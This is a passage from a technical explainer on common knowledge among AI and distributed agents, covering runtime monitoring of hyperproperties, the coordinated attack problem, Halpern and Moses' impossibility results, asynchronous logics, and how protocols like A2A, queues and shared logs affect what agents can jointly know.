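When r0 arrives, it isn't linked to r2 or r3, because in those runs A has seen a hazard and B has received an alert. The last run, r1, connects r0 to the other two, because A cannot tell r1 from r2 and B cannot tell r1 from r0. The monitor can now conclude that the hazard was not common knowledge in r3, a run it received at the start and in which every message was delivered.

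Logging more runs cannot reverse this verdict. Let T be the set of runs logged so far and T′ any larger set that contains T. Whether an agent can tell two runs apart depends only on those two runs, so every link in T, and therefore every chain of links, is also in T′. A run's common-knowledge set can therefore grow but never shrink. If the set already contains a run without a hazard, it always will. The specification applies to every logged run, including r3, so it remains violated.

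A verdict of "no violation so far" is never final, because the next run may supply a missing link. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for HyperLTL. No finite set of runs can confirm a formula that uses only "for all runs", unless the formula is true of every possible system. A monitor therefore can't confirm E² either.

A monitor may also have to wait a long time for the run that reveals a violation. If one alert in 1,000 goes missing, there is a 37% chance that none will go missing in the first 1,000 runs with a hazard. The monitor would then find no violation, even though the hazard was not common knowledge in any of those runs.

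Some specifications, such as "on some run, the hazard becomes common knowledge", can never get a final verdict of satisfied or violated. A new run could be the first to satisfy this one, or it could add a link that destroys common knowledge on the only run that did. Specifications that require an agent to remain ignorant have the same problem. They typically require every run to have a partner that looks the same to the agent but in which the secret fact is false. Later logs may supply a missing partner or add a run that lacks one. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a large class of formulas with this "for all, there is some" pattern can never get a final verdict from logs alone.

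### Models that leave out a failure

The same proof applies to a model that a designer writes by hand. Suppose the designer assumes that alerts always arrive and so includes only r0, r2 and r3. A model checker will correctly report that the hazard becomes common knowledge in this model, even though it does not in the real plant.

Leaving a possible failure out of the model can only make common knowledge look easier to achieve. A violation found in an incomplete model is therefore still real, provided that the runs in the model can happen, but confirming common knowledge requires a model that includes every possible run. Adding impossible runs can create a false violation but never a false confirmation, so Beutner and colleagues can use an upper bound on X to prove that a fact is common knowledge.

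A monitor can use a model to fill gaps in its logs. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, add generators, which are functions that construct further runs, often from logged ones. They prove that generated runs can safely replace logged runs after "for all" if the generated runs include every run of the system. After "for some", the generated runs must all be runs of the system.

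In the alert example, a generator could start from r3, remove the reply to get r2, remove the alert as well to get r1, and add the quiet run r0. The monitor would then find the violation after a single logged run, without waiting for a real alert to go missing. But the generator can only produce failures its designer thought of.

### How MoSo works

MoSo is the monitoring tool from *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*. It works in the sequential model:

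1. Before any runs arrive, MoSo works out from the formula which verdicts would be final.
2. When a run arrives, MoSo adds it to the set of logged runs.
3. It builds each set X that the formula needs by adding linked runs until nothing changes, then evaluates the formula.
4. If the formula is false and a violation would be final, MoSo reports the violation and stops. If the formula is true and a "yes" would be final, it reports that and stops. Otherwise, it waits for the next run.

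Step 1 applies a rule to each part of the formula. For example, if φ can only change from true to false as runs arrive, the same holds for "φ holds on every run in X", because X only grows. Negation reverses the direction. A verdict marked final under these rules never changes, but some final verdicts may not be marked.

MoSo reuses earlier work because restarting step 3 for every run would be slow. It continues building X from the previous version and stores results that can no longer change. If some run made a "for some" formula true last time, MoSo checks that run first. It also stores runs in a tree, so that those with the same beginning or ending share space.

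### What MoSo has found

The first test used the sender and receiver from the earlier example, in which the arrival of a message never becomes common knowledge. MoSo found the violation every time. Some of the average times were:

| Steps per run | Number of runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 75 | 5.98 |
| 60 | 115 | 48.83 |
| 80 | 155 | 230.71 |

Between the second and last rows, the length and number of runs both roughly double, and the time increases 39-fold. A busy team of agents could soon produce too many logs for MoSo. MoSo is slow partly because it lets a formula link runs in any way and has to compare them in pairs. For common knowledge alone, the previous section's method of grouping and merging runs is faster.

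On the muddy children puzzle, MoSo took 0.1 seconds with two children and 0.4 seconds with nine. The children had too few rounds of answers to reach common knowledge, so there was always a violation to find. When the formula used "there is a set X" instead of defining X as the smallest set, MoSo had to try every subset of the runs. It took 1.1 seconds with three children and exceeded the one-minute limit with four or more.

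*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* contrasts these results with model checking, which had worked for only four children. But the model checker had a harder task, since it can prove that common knowledge holds, whereas MoSo only had to find a violation among randomly chosen runs.

Another test counted how many runs MoSo needed before it found the violation. The table gives averages over ten trials:

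| Rounds of answers | 2 children | 3 children | 4 children | 5 children | 6 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 | | 15.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 3 | | | 31.0 | 33.1 | 12.7 |
| 4 | | | | 63.0 | 43.3 |
| 5 | | | | | 127.0 |

Each column ends one round before the children would reach common knowledge. With six children, MoSo needed about 4 runs with no communication and 127 with five rounds. More communication lets the children tell more runs apart, so a random run has fewer links to reveal. The last number in each column also roughly doubles with each extra child. A monitor therefore takes longest to detect that a group lacks common knowledge when the group is just short of it, and a few hundred clean logs are weak evidence that a large team that communicates a lot has common knowledge.

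### Logs of different lengths

Real jobs don't all take the same number of steps, so a monitor has to make their logs equally long. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* suggests padding shorter runs to match the longest or cropping longer runs to match the shortest. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues pad by treating every fact as false after a log ends. In their later work on trees and acyclic graphs, Finkbeiner and colleagues instead repeat the last step forever.

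The choice can change the verdict. Suppose the alarm is on at all three steps of a short log. In a long log, it is on for four steps and off at the fifth. The table gives the truth of "eventually the alarm is off" in each:

| Treatment | Short log | Long log |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each log at its own length | False | True |
| Crop both to three steps | False | False |
| Pad the short log with steps where every fact is false | True | True |
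| Pad the short log by repeating its last step | False | True |

Cropping the long log removes the step where the alarm turns off. Padding the short log with steps in which every fact is false turns the alarm off there, although nobody recorded that. Repeating the short log's last step gives the original answers here but can give wrong answers for other properties. For instance, "eventually the alarm is on for four steps in a row" is false for the original short log but true for the padded one.

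Whether the monitor finds common knowledge can also depend on whether it crops or pads logs of different lengths. Suppose A and B share a log in which a hazard entry appears at the fourth step of a five-step run. A second run has no hazard and ends after three steps. If the monitor crops both runs to three steps, the entry disappears. If B has no other way to detect hazards, it can no longer tell the runs apart, and the monitor reports that the hazard never becomes common knowledge. If the monitor instead pads the shorter run with two empty steps, both agents can tell the runs apart at the fourth step, and the monitor reports no violation. That result is correct if the job had ended after three steps, but wrong if the recording failed and a false hazard entry would have appeared next.

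Changing the length can undo a verdict that was supposed to be final. Suppose the specification requires common knowledge that the alarm will eventually turn off. The monitor receives the short log first and reports a violation. When the long log arrives, the monitor pads the short one with steps in which every fact is false. The alarm then turns off in both runs, so the violation disappears. The proof that violations are final assumes that runs already in the set do not change. A designer can ensure this by choosing one length before monitoring starts.

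### Agents that keep running

Some agents never finish, such as those that control a plant day and night. Chalupa and colleagues point out that a monitor's evidence can then grow when a new run starts or an existing run continues. They mark the end of each finished run with a special symbol, so the monitor can distinguish a finished run in which the line never shut from an unfinished one in which it has not shut yet.

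While a run continues, the monitor may be able to confirm an "eventually" requirement but can never reject it, and the reverse is true for "always". A deadline avoids this problem. For example, the hazard requirement tests the agents' knowledge exactly d steps after a detection, so the monitor can evaluate it on the existing logs as soon as those d steps have passed.

A plant that operates for a year produces only one run, and there are no other runs to link it to. To look for missing common knowledge, we have to cut the plant's log into shorter windows and treat each as a run.

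If we start windows only when an agent detects a hazard, every window contains a hazard, so no chain can lead to a run without one, and the monitor will never find a violation. Windows that start at fixed times and include quiet periods avoid this.

An agent may also remember things from before the window started. Two windows can then look the same in the logs even though the agent can tell them apart, which creates false links and possibly false violations. To prevent this, each window should begin with a record of everything the agent carries over from earlier windows.

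### Updates and mixed logs

If a developer changes an agent's model, instructions or tools between runs, the old and new logs come from different systems. For example, if the plant's developers replace the alerts with a reliable shared log but the monitor keeps the old runs, it will still report a violation that the new system doesn't have. Mixing logs adds runs, so it can create a false violation but can't hide a real one.

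Deleting the old logs can also be wrong. Suppose the developers make the alerts reliable but don't tell the agents. As far as A and B know, an alert can still go missing, so they still consider the old runs possible. A monitor should therefore record which version of each agent was running and what the other agents had learned about the change.

Logs can also differ because different software recorded them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace the behaviour of language-model agents, finds that frameworks record different things and have no common format. If one framework records incoming messages and another doesn't, a monitor could wrongly conclude from a missing record that a message never arrived.

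### What to record for a team of AI agents

Above all, the monitor needs a record of what each agent has observed, because this determines which runs are linked. Logs often omit these observations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that an existing collection of failures by teams of language-model agents contained only the agents' outputs. They built a new collection that also records the inputs of every step. An AI system asked to identify the step that caused each failure was right 30% of the time with full records and 19% without the inputs. Missing inputs are a worse problem for common knowledge, because without them a monitor can't establish which runs an agent could tell apart.

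Saving every input exactly can also keep a monitor from finding violations. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can store a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text. Two prompts with equal hashes are almost certainly identical, so the monitor can compare prompts without storing them. But if every prompt includes the time or a job number, no two will ever match. Each run's common-knowledge set will then contain only that run, and the monitor will never find a violation. The designer therefore has to decide which differences between inputs count. If the monitor ignores differences that affect what an agent does, it will create false links between runs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws a related lesson from 90 studies, that even a detailed log may not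 provide enough evidence.

The logs must also be complete. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats an incomplete log as complete can miss a violation or report a false one. Suppose the plant's alerts always arrive, so r1 is impossible. In r2, B receives the alert, but the record of its arrival is lost. The log then matches r1's, so the monitor links it to r0 and reports a violation, although the hazard was common knowledge. A reported violation is therefore final only if the logs behind it are accurate.

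*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect missing records. Each agent numbers its own events, so a gap in the numbers reveals a loss. Losing an agent's last event leaves no gap, so each agent also regularly reports its highest number so far and the time up to which its record is complete. If an agent stays silent for too long, the monitor marks its record as unavailable. The monitor must time the silence with its own clock, because whatever stops the agent's reports will also stop any other signals from it.

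Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a simulated swarm of four robots whose plans came from a language model. There were nine violations, each involving several robots. In three cases, a central monitor that used whatever records arrived gave a false all-clear, while a monitor with the full method never did. In another test, leaving out the regular reports reduced the data sent by less than 7% but caused false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks.

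They concentrate on violations that a few recorded events can prove, whatever else happened. A missing record can hide such a violation but cannot create one. With common knowledge, a missing record can also make a violation appear where there is none. Two runs are linked when an agent observed nothing in one that it did not also observe in the other, and a missing record can make unlinked runs look linked. The monitor therefore needs complete records both to report a violation and to report that it has found none.

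Agents should likewise record when they join or leave the team. When Kekatos and colleagues' monitor treated a silent robot as having left, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it treated the robot as still a member, it left unresolved 27 checks that a record of the departure would have settled. Neither problem occurred when the log included joins and departures.

A monitor can't tell from event numbers that a whole run is missing. If a fault stops the agents from communicating, it may also stop them from saving their logs, so the lost runs may be the ones that contain the missing links. The software that assigns jobs could number each one before it starts, so that the monitor can at least count the logs that never arrived.

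## What happens when messages can be lost or delayed?

For many systems, we can tell from the way messages travel that the agents lack common knowledge, without using a model checker or a monitor. Halpern and Moses proved that agents cannot gain common knowledge by exchanging messages that may go missing, however many of them arrive. They also proved that guaranteed delivery is not enough if its timing is uncertain.

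### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the best-known example in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley below. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but if only one attacks, it will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. On this night, the messenger gets through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange an attack?

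If messages can be lost, no amount of time is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the message arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack without a reply. B replies, but B knows that A is waiting for the reply, so B will not attack without knowing that it arrived. A then has to confirm the reply, but A will not attack without knowing that this confirmation arrived, so every message requires another.

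Halpern and Moses turn this into a proof by counting the messages that arrive before the attack. Suppose some method lets the generals attack together, and take the smallest number of deliveries with which it works. At least one message must arrive, because otherwise B would know nothing of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost. Since the generals only attack together, the other general would attack too. The method would then work with fewer deliveries, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

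### Why an attack requires common knowledge

The same result follows from two facts about common knowledge. One is that the generals cannot attack without it, which is a case of Moses' theorem about simultaneous actions. As in that theorem, what each general does depends only on what that general has observed. Suppose that neither general ever attacks alone and that both are attacking:

1. In any run that A cannot tell from the actual one, A has observed the same things and so is attacking.
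2. A never attacks alone, so B is attacking in that run as well. A therefore knows that both are attacking.
3. B knows it by the same argument. So whenever both are attacking, everyone knows that both are attacking.
4. This is true in every run, including the runs that the generals consider possible. So everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for every level.

The last step uses what Halpern and Moses call the induction rule: if everyone knows a fact whenever it is true, then it is common knowledge whenever it is true.

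### Why unreliable messages cannot create it

The other fact is that the generals' messages cannot create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call communication not guaranteed if a system meets two conditions. First, at any moment, it is possible that no more messages will arrive. Second, an agent that has received nothing since a given moment cannot rule out that no other agent has received anything since then.

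Their theorem compares any run with a silent run, which has the same start and the same clock readings but no arriving messages. At any given time, exactly the same facts are common knowledge in both runs.

The proof removes deliveries one at a time, starting with the last. Some agent other than the receiver of that delivery receives nothing after it, so by the condition about silence, this agent cannot rule out a run in which the delivery never happened. The two runs are linked and therefore have the same common-knowledge set, so the same facts are common knowledge in both. We can then remove the last delivery from the new run, and so on until none are left.

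In the silent run, neither general attacks, so it is not common knowledge that they are both attacking. By the theorem, it is not common knowledge in any other run either, so with any correct method for coordinating the attack, the generals never attack.

In the muddy children puzzle, some finite level of "everyone knows" was always enough. The generals can reach any finite level if enough messages arrive, but no finite level lets them attack.

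The theorem still allows some facts to become common knowledge. If the generals share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge, without any messages, that it is five o'clock. They could also have agreed on an attack at dawn before they separated. Halpern and Moses also mention information that a designer puts into every processor before it joins the system. The designer of a team of AI agents can do the same with shared instructions, but only for facts and plans available before the team starts.

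The proof does not rely on the possibility that messages stop arriving permanently, so it also applies to systems in which every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

### A message that takes one or two seconds

A limit on the delay does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose that A sends B an alert, which always arrives after either one second or two. Both agents know this, and it is common knowledge that they do. The alert does not say when A sent it. (In Halpern and Moses' version, the message arrives either at once or after a fixed delay, but the argument is the same.)

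Suppose A sends the alert at second 0 and it arrives at second 1. B then knows that A has sent it, but A can't be sure that B has it until second 2.

A does not know that B knows that A is sure until second 3. As far as A can tell, the alert took two seconds and reached B at second 2. B would then have to allow that A sent it at second 1 and would not be sure until second 3. Each further "A knows that B knows" takes another second, which is the difference between the slowest and the fastest delivery. If the delay were always the same, however long, these further steps would take no extra time.

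We can also follow the links between runs. The table starts from the actual run and shows what the agents cannot rule out at second 3.

| Links | Alert sent | Alert arrives | Who cannot tell this run from the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Second 0 | Second 1 | |
| 1 | Second 0 | Second 2 | A |
| 2 | Second 1 | Second 2 | B |
| 3 | Second 1 | Second 3 | A |
| 4 | Second 2 | Second 3 | B |
| 5 | Second 2 | Second 4 | A |
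| 6 | Second 4 | Second 5 | B, which has received nothing by second 3 |

In the last run, A has not yet sent the alert at second 3. So E⁵ holds then for "A has sent the alert", but E⁶ fails. Each second makes the chain two links longer. At second 10, the agents have 19 levels of "everyone knows", but the chain still ends in a run without an alert.

The alert would become common knowledge at second 2 if every message took exactly two seconds. The same would happen if A and B shared a clock and the alert included its sending time, as in the earlier example of a dated message. In either case, B could rule out every run with a different sending time.

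### Real systems have no exact timing

In a real network, message delivery times and computer start times are not known exactly. Halpern and Moses describe such systems as having temporal imprecision, meaning that, at any point, everything an agent has observed could have happened to it very slightly later without any other agent noticing.

This lets us follow links backwards in time. Suppose A could be running a thousandth of a second late. B has observed the same things in the actual run and in the run where A is late, so B links the two. In the late run, A has observed only what it had observed a thousandth of a second earlier in the actual run, so A links those two moments. Together, these two links take us back a thousandth of a second, and repeating them takes us back to the start. So nothing can become common knowledge unless it already was at the start.

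Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, agents cannot attain common knowledge of anything new in a practical distributed system. A model that counts time in steps can hide this because it treats everything within a step as simultaneous. The shared log in the earlier examples produced common knowledge only under this simplification.

### Three meanings of "synchronous"

The word "synchronous" can describe the logic, the agents or the messages:

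| What is synchronous | Meaning | Example of the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | A formula compares step 5 of one run with step 5 of another | A formula can compare step 5 of one run with step 8 of another |
| The agents | Every agent sees a shared clock, so it can tell step 5 from step 6 even if nothing else changes | An agent notices only when its other observations change |
| The messages | Every message arrives at a time known in advance | A message takes one or two seconds, or goes missing |

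Halpern and Moses' results are about what can happen in a system, so none of them depends on how a logic compares runs. They depend on the messages and the agents:

- **Lost messages and unlimited delays.** These prevent agents from gaining common knowledge through messages even if the agents share a perfect clock.
- **A delay of one or two seconds.** A shared clock does not help by itself. In the table above, both agents know that it is second 3. It helps only if the message also states when its sender sent it.
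- **Temporal imprecision.** This requires both uncertain messages and agents without an exact shared clock. With such a clock, an agent that was running late would notice.

A synchronous logic is easy to confuse with synchronous agents because its formulas often assume that agents can count steps. Suppose that agent 1 observes only an alarm, and that we define π ~₁ π′ as □(alarm(π) ↔ alarm(π′)), as before. If the alarm turns on at step 3 in one run and step 4 in another, the formula treats the runs as distinguishable to agent 1. That is correct if the agent can count steps, but otherwise the formula omits a link between two runs that the agent can't tell apart. The common-knowledge set may then be too small, and the specification may accept a system in which the agents lack common knowledge. Most of the model-checking and monitoring results above assume that agents can count steps.

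### Comparing runs at different speeds

Researchers first relaxed the comparison between runs for work on computer security. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (Baumeister, Coenen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a compiler that splits one instruction into two, so that the program calculates a value in a register before writing it to memory. Two runs may then write the same values in the same order but at different steps. Under HyperLTL, this difference counts as a leak of secret information, even though an observer who sees only the memory cannot tell the runs apart.

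Baumeister and colleagues add a trajectory to HyperLTL, which decides at each moment which runs move forward and which wait. A formula can require the runs to match under some trajectory or under all of them. Model checking becomes undecidable, even for formulas that use only "for all runs". For restricted kinds of formula, however, they translate the problem into ordinary HyperLTL. They used this method to verify several compiler optimisations and a protocol for communication between chips.

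*Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL* (Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez, 2021) proposes two other ways to compare such runs. In Stuttering HyperLTL, each temporal operator has a list of formulas and skips every step at which none of them changes. With "alarm" on the list, the runs "off, off, on, off …" and "off, on, on, on, off …" both become "off, on, off …". In Context HyperLTL, a formula can move some runs forward while the others stay where they are. Model checking is undecidable for both logics in general. For Stuttering HyperLTL, it is decidable and no harder than for HyperLTL if every operator that compares runs uses the same list.

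Hyper²LTL also compares runs step by step, but Beutner and colleagues show that it does not need new operators. For each run, we build the smallest set X that contains the run and is closed under repeating a step:

∀π₁ ∈ X. ∀π₂. ((π₁ = π₂) U (π₁ = π₂ and □(π₁ = ○π₂))) → π₂ ∈ X

Here π₁ = π₂ means that π₁ and π₂ agree on every fact at the current step, and π₁ = ○π₂ means that π₁ at the current step agrees with π₂ at the next step. The formula requires π₂ to match π₁ up to some step, repeat that step, and then stay one step behind. Beutner and colleagues print the formula without the second "π₁ = π₂", but without it the extra step could be anything. The sequence π₂ does not have to be a run of the system.

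If the set starts with "off, on, off …", the rule adds "off, off, on, off …" and "off, on, on, off …", then slower versions of those, and so on. To compare two runs regardless of speed, we build a set for each and check whether a member of one set matches a member of the other at every step. The rule has the same form as the closure rule for common knowledge, so HySO can approximate these sets too.

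### Agents without a clock

*Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (Bombardelli, Bozzelli and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to knowledge and distinguishes two kinds of perfect recall. With synchronous perfect recall, an agent remembers what it observed at every step. With asynchronous perfect recall, it remembers the order of its observations but not how long each one lasted.

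An agent without a clock may confuse step 5 of one run with step 8 of another, or with step 8 of the same run. The logic therefore has quantifiers that choose both a run and a moment in it. It also has operators for the past, so a formula can compare everything an agent has observed up to each of the two moments.

Bombardelli and colleagues prove that their logic can express every formula of LTL with K under both kinds of recall. Model checking is decidable for a large part of the logic. This part covers every formula of LTL with K under synchronous recall, but only formulas about a single agent's knowledge under asynchronous recall, which rules out "A knows that B knows". These results do not cover common knowledge (C).

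For common knowledge among agents without clocks, we can combine Beutner and colleagues' two closure rules:

1. Build a set Y that contains every run of the system and every slowed-down version of one.
2. Build X from the actual run. If a run is in X, add its slowed-down versions, and add any run in Y that looks the same to some agent at every step.
3. Check whether the fact holds on every run in X.

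This covers what the agents could conclude from complete runs, provided that slowing a run down does not change whether the fact in question is true. For example, the fact could be "the alarm goes on at some point" but not "the alarm goes on at step 5".

### Why an asynchronous logic does not create common knowledge

These logics describe asynchronous systems more accurately, but they do not make common knowledge easier to achieve. If an agent cannot tell two moments apart with a clock, it cannot tell them apart without one. Removing the clock can therefore only add pairs of moments that an agent cannot tell apart, so any fact about the system that is common knowledge among agents without a clock would also be common knowledge if they had one.

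The reverse is not true, even if messages have perfect timing. Suppose A can send an alert at any step, and it always arrives exactly two steps later. A observes only whether it has sent the alert, and B observes only whether the alert has arrived. With a shared clock, the alert becomes common knowledge two steps after A sends it.

Without a clock, A's observations stay the same after it sends the alert, so however long A waits, it can't rule out that it has only just sent it. Just after A sends the alert, B has received nothing and can't rule out that A hasn't sent one. These two links lead to a moment without an alert, so E² fails. The system would have satisfied a synchronous specification.

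Relaxing the timing in another part of the formula has a different effect. Suppose we want the plant's agents to have common knowledge of *when* lines 4 and 5 will shut. The formula compares the shutting times in every pair of runs in X. If we let the runs in each pair move at different speeds but leave the links unchanged, the formula requires only common knowledge of the *order* in which the lines shut. The agents may be able to meet this requirement, but only because it is weaker.

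### Queues, retries, timeouts and tool calls

Software for AI agents rarely delivers messages at a known time. Each of its usual methods for handling delays and failures falls under one of Halpern and Moses' results.

A queue holds a message until the receiving agent is free. If the agent's current task could take any length of time, the delay has no limit. The result about unlimited delays then applies even if the queue never loses a message.

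Retries raise the chance that two agents act together, but they don't make it common knowledge that they will. Suppose that 1% of attempts fail, independently of one another, and that the sender gives up after three. One message in a million will be lost. A run in which the message is lost is therefore still possible, so the first theorem applies. If the sender never gives up, the message may eventually arrive, but again with no limit on the delay.

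With a timeout, a sender stops waiting for a reply after a fixed time. It then knows that no reply has come, but not whether its request or the reply went missing. The receiver may still carry out the request later. A timeout can also make things worse if the sender then changes its plan, because the receiver may not know that the sender has stopped waiting.

Concurrent tool calls cause a different problem. Suppose the valve agent requests a pressure reading and a delivery schedule at the same time, and its software passes on the results together once both arrive. If the pressure reading arrives first in one run and the schedule arrives first in another, a log of everything the software received would differ, but the agent cannot tell the runs apart. The specification should therefore compare runs by the inputs the agent receives, not by the events in its software.

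An agent built on a language model receives a sequence of messages and tool results. Unless its software adds timestamps, the agent cannot tell whether a result took a second or an hour, so asynchronous recall describes it better. Even with timestamps, the agent sees the time only when it receives a new input.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol provides

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, August 2026) announced that the project was joining the Agentic AI Foundation. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

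The agent that requests a task is called the client, and the agent that carries it out runs on a server. According to Svix's *a2a protocol*, version 1.0 gives the client three ways to get results:

- **A direct response.** The server returns the result of a quick task in its reply to the request.
- **Streaming.** The client keeps a connection open, and the server sends updates through it as they happen.
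- **Push notifications.** The client registers a web address and disconnects. The server then sends each update to that address as a separate request.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes push notifications as asynchronous. Agents do not have to support every method. For instance, a sample agent from the Agentic AI Foundation declares support for streaming but not for push notifications.

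Push notifications are ordinary web requests, and Svix points out that the server therefore faces the usual problems of sending them, including what to do when the receiver is down. Retries can also change the order of updates. If "line 4 is shut" fails to arrive and the server sends "line 4 is open again" before retrying, the client receives them in the wrong order. Each update then needs a number or a time so that the client can sort them.

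As long as connections can fail, none of the three methods can create common knowledge. When a client receives a direct response, it knows that the server received its request. But the server does not know whether the response arrived, just as B did not know whether its reply arrived in the alert example. Streaming and push notifications add more messages, each of which can also fail to arrive.

If every update were certain to arrive exactly once and in the right order, agents could rely on eventually having the complete history, which would prevent many practical errors. But the updates still could not create common knowledge if there were no limit on the delay. To create common knowledge, the protocol would need a maximum delay, a timestamp on every message and a clock that all the agents share.

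### Shared logs and broadcasts

These problems can also arise with a shared log, even though the agents do not send one another anything. The earlier example assumed that both agents read the log in the same step, but in practice an agent has to look at the log, or its software has to copy the entry into the agent's next input.

Reading an entry is therefore like receiving a message. If an agent might never look at the log again, the entry can be lost for that agent. The four language-model agents in the experiment described earlier usually didn't look again unless their instructions told them to. If an agent is certain to look but might take any length of time, the delay has no limit. If every agent looks within one or two seconds but the entries have no timestamps, the agents are in the same position as A and B in the table above.

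Read receipts don't give agents common knowledge of an entry. The writer learns from a receipt that another agent has read the entry. But the receipt is itself an entry, and the other agent doesn't know whether the writer has read it.

Halpern and Moses find the same gap in the muddy children puzzle. Even if it is common knowledge that all the children hear and understand their father, each may understand him at a slightly different moment, so strictly speaking his announcement does not create common knowledge. The usual solution assumes that the children understand him simultaneously.

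The log may also exist in several copies on different machines. Halpern and Moses point out that the sites of a distributed database generally record a transaction at slightly different times, which leaves a "window of vulnerability" in which the copies disagree. During that window, two agents could read different copies at the same instant, and only one of them would find the entry.

Halpern and Moses describe a broadcast channel, which sends the same message to everyone, by its minimum delay and its spread. The spread is the longest possible time between when the first agent receives a message and when the last one does. If the spread is zero, the message becomes common knowledge as soon as it arrives, because everyone who receives it knows that all the others are receiving it too. Otherwise, the agents get only a weaker form of shared knowledge.

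A designer can come close to a spread of zero by running the agents in rounds. The software waits until every agent has finished the round, adds their messages to the log, and gives them all the updated log at the start of the next round. No agent can start round 8 without the entries from round 7, and all of them know this. In a model that counts rounds instead of seconds, each entry becomes common knowledge at the start of the next round.

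This is enough for agents that have to choose matching actions for the same round, but not for agents whose actions have to coincide to within a fraction of a second, because the agents do not all start a round at the same instant. The team also has to wait for its slowest member, and if one agent stops responding, the others cannot continue until the software removes it and tells them.

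## Which weaker forms of shared knowledge are attainable, and what do they suffice for?

Distributed databases commit transactions every day, even though message delays are uncertain and clocks are never exact. Halpern and Moses explain that ordinary common knowledge corresponds to acting at exactly the same moment, which few tasks require. Agents usually only need to act within a few seconds of one another, when their own clocks show a certain time, or eventually. Each of these kinds of coordination has its own weaker form of common knowledge, which real systems can often attain.

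### Common knowledge with looser timing

Ordinary common knowledge of p is the greatest fixpoint of X = E(p and X). Halpern and Moses keep this equation and change only the meaning of "everyone knows":

| Form | Equation | What "everyone knows" means |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge within a time bound ε | X = E^ε(p and X) | Some period of length ε includes the present, and each agent knows the fact at some moment in it |
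| Eventual common knowledge | X = E^◇(p and X) | Each agent knows the fact at some moment in the run |
| Timestamped common knowledge | X = E^T(p and X) | Each agent knows the fact when its own clock shows T |

**Within a time bound.** In the last section, A sent B an alert that took one or two seconds to arrive and did not state its sending time. The fact that A had sent it never became common knowledge, but it becomes common knowledge within a bound of one second. Let q be "A sent the alert at least a second ago". A knows q one second after sending the alert. B knows q as soon as the alert arrives, because every alert takes at least a second. So whenever q is true, each agent knows it at some moment in a one-second period that includes the present. The induction rule works for this form too, so q is common knowledge within one second. If A acts one second after sending the alert and B acts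 when it arrives, they act at most a second apart.

ε-common knowledge requires a limit on message delay. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, agents cannot attain it by exchanging them, however large ε is.

Suppose every message is certain to reach all the agents but may take any length of time. An agent that receives a message knows that every other agent has received it or will. The group then has **eventual common knowledge** of the message, which is enough for actions that every agent will take at some point if any agent does.

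The two generals cannot attain even this, because their messengers may be captured. When messages can be lost, sending them cannot create common knowledge within a time bound, or even eventual common knowledge, of a fact that would never reach that level in a run without messages. The generals therefore can't even ensure that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

Even if the generals exchange confirmations forever and every one arrives, they still lack eventual common knowledge. This is so even though "everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know..." holds to every finite depth k. The infinite list of levels is equivalent to the fixpoint for ordinary common knowledge, but for eventual common knowledge the fixpoint is stronger. Coordinated action corresponds to the fixpoint.

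Agents can sometimes learn more from a missing message than from one that arrives. In another of Halpern and Moses' examples, two agents, A and B, have exact clocks and send each other an "OK" at every step. Each stops sending as soon as an expected "OK" fails to arrive. If a message from A goes missing, B notices one step later and sends nothing, so A notices one step after that. The agents then have common knowledge, to within one step, that a message has gone missing. Two agents with an unreliable connection can therefore agree in advance to stop work within one step of each other if the connection fails, but they cannot use it to arrange a joint start.

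Suppose messages take at most two seconds and the agents' clocks differ by at most one second. If A sends a message marked 12:00:00, it will have arrived by the time either agent's clock shows 12:00:03. Both agents know this in advance, so they have timestamped common knowledge of the message when their own clocks show 12:00:03.

What this is worth depends on the clocks:

- If they always agree, it is equivalent to ordinary common knowledge at that time.
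- If they are never more than ε apart, it implies common knowledge within the time bound ε.
- If we know only that each clock will show T at some point, it implies eventual common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses suggest that the "clock" can count the phases of a protocol instead of seconds. The agents in the last section that worked in rounds did not all start round 8 at the same instant, but they had timestamped common knowledge of the earlier log entries, with "the start of round 8" as the timestamp.

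In the two forms that allow a delay, the agents may know a fact at different moments, so the fact need not be true now. If a valve opens and closes repeatedly, "the valve is open" and "the valve is closed" can both satisfy E^ε. A specification should therefore use facts that stay true, such as "the valve closed at step 4".

### When agents can act as if they had common knowledge

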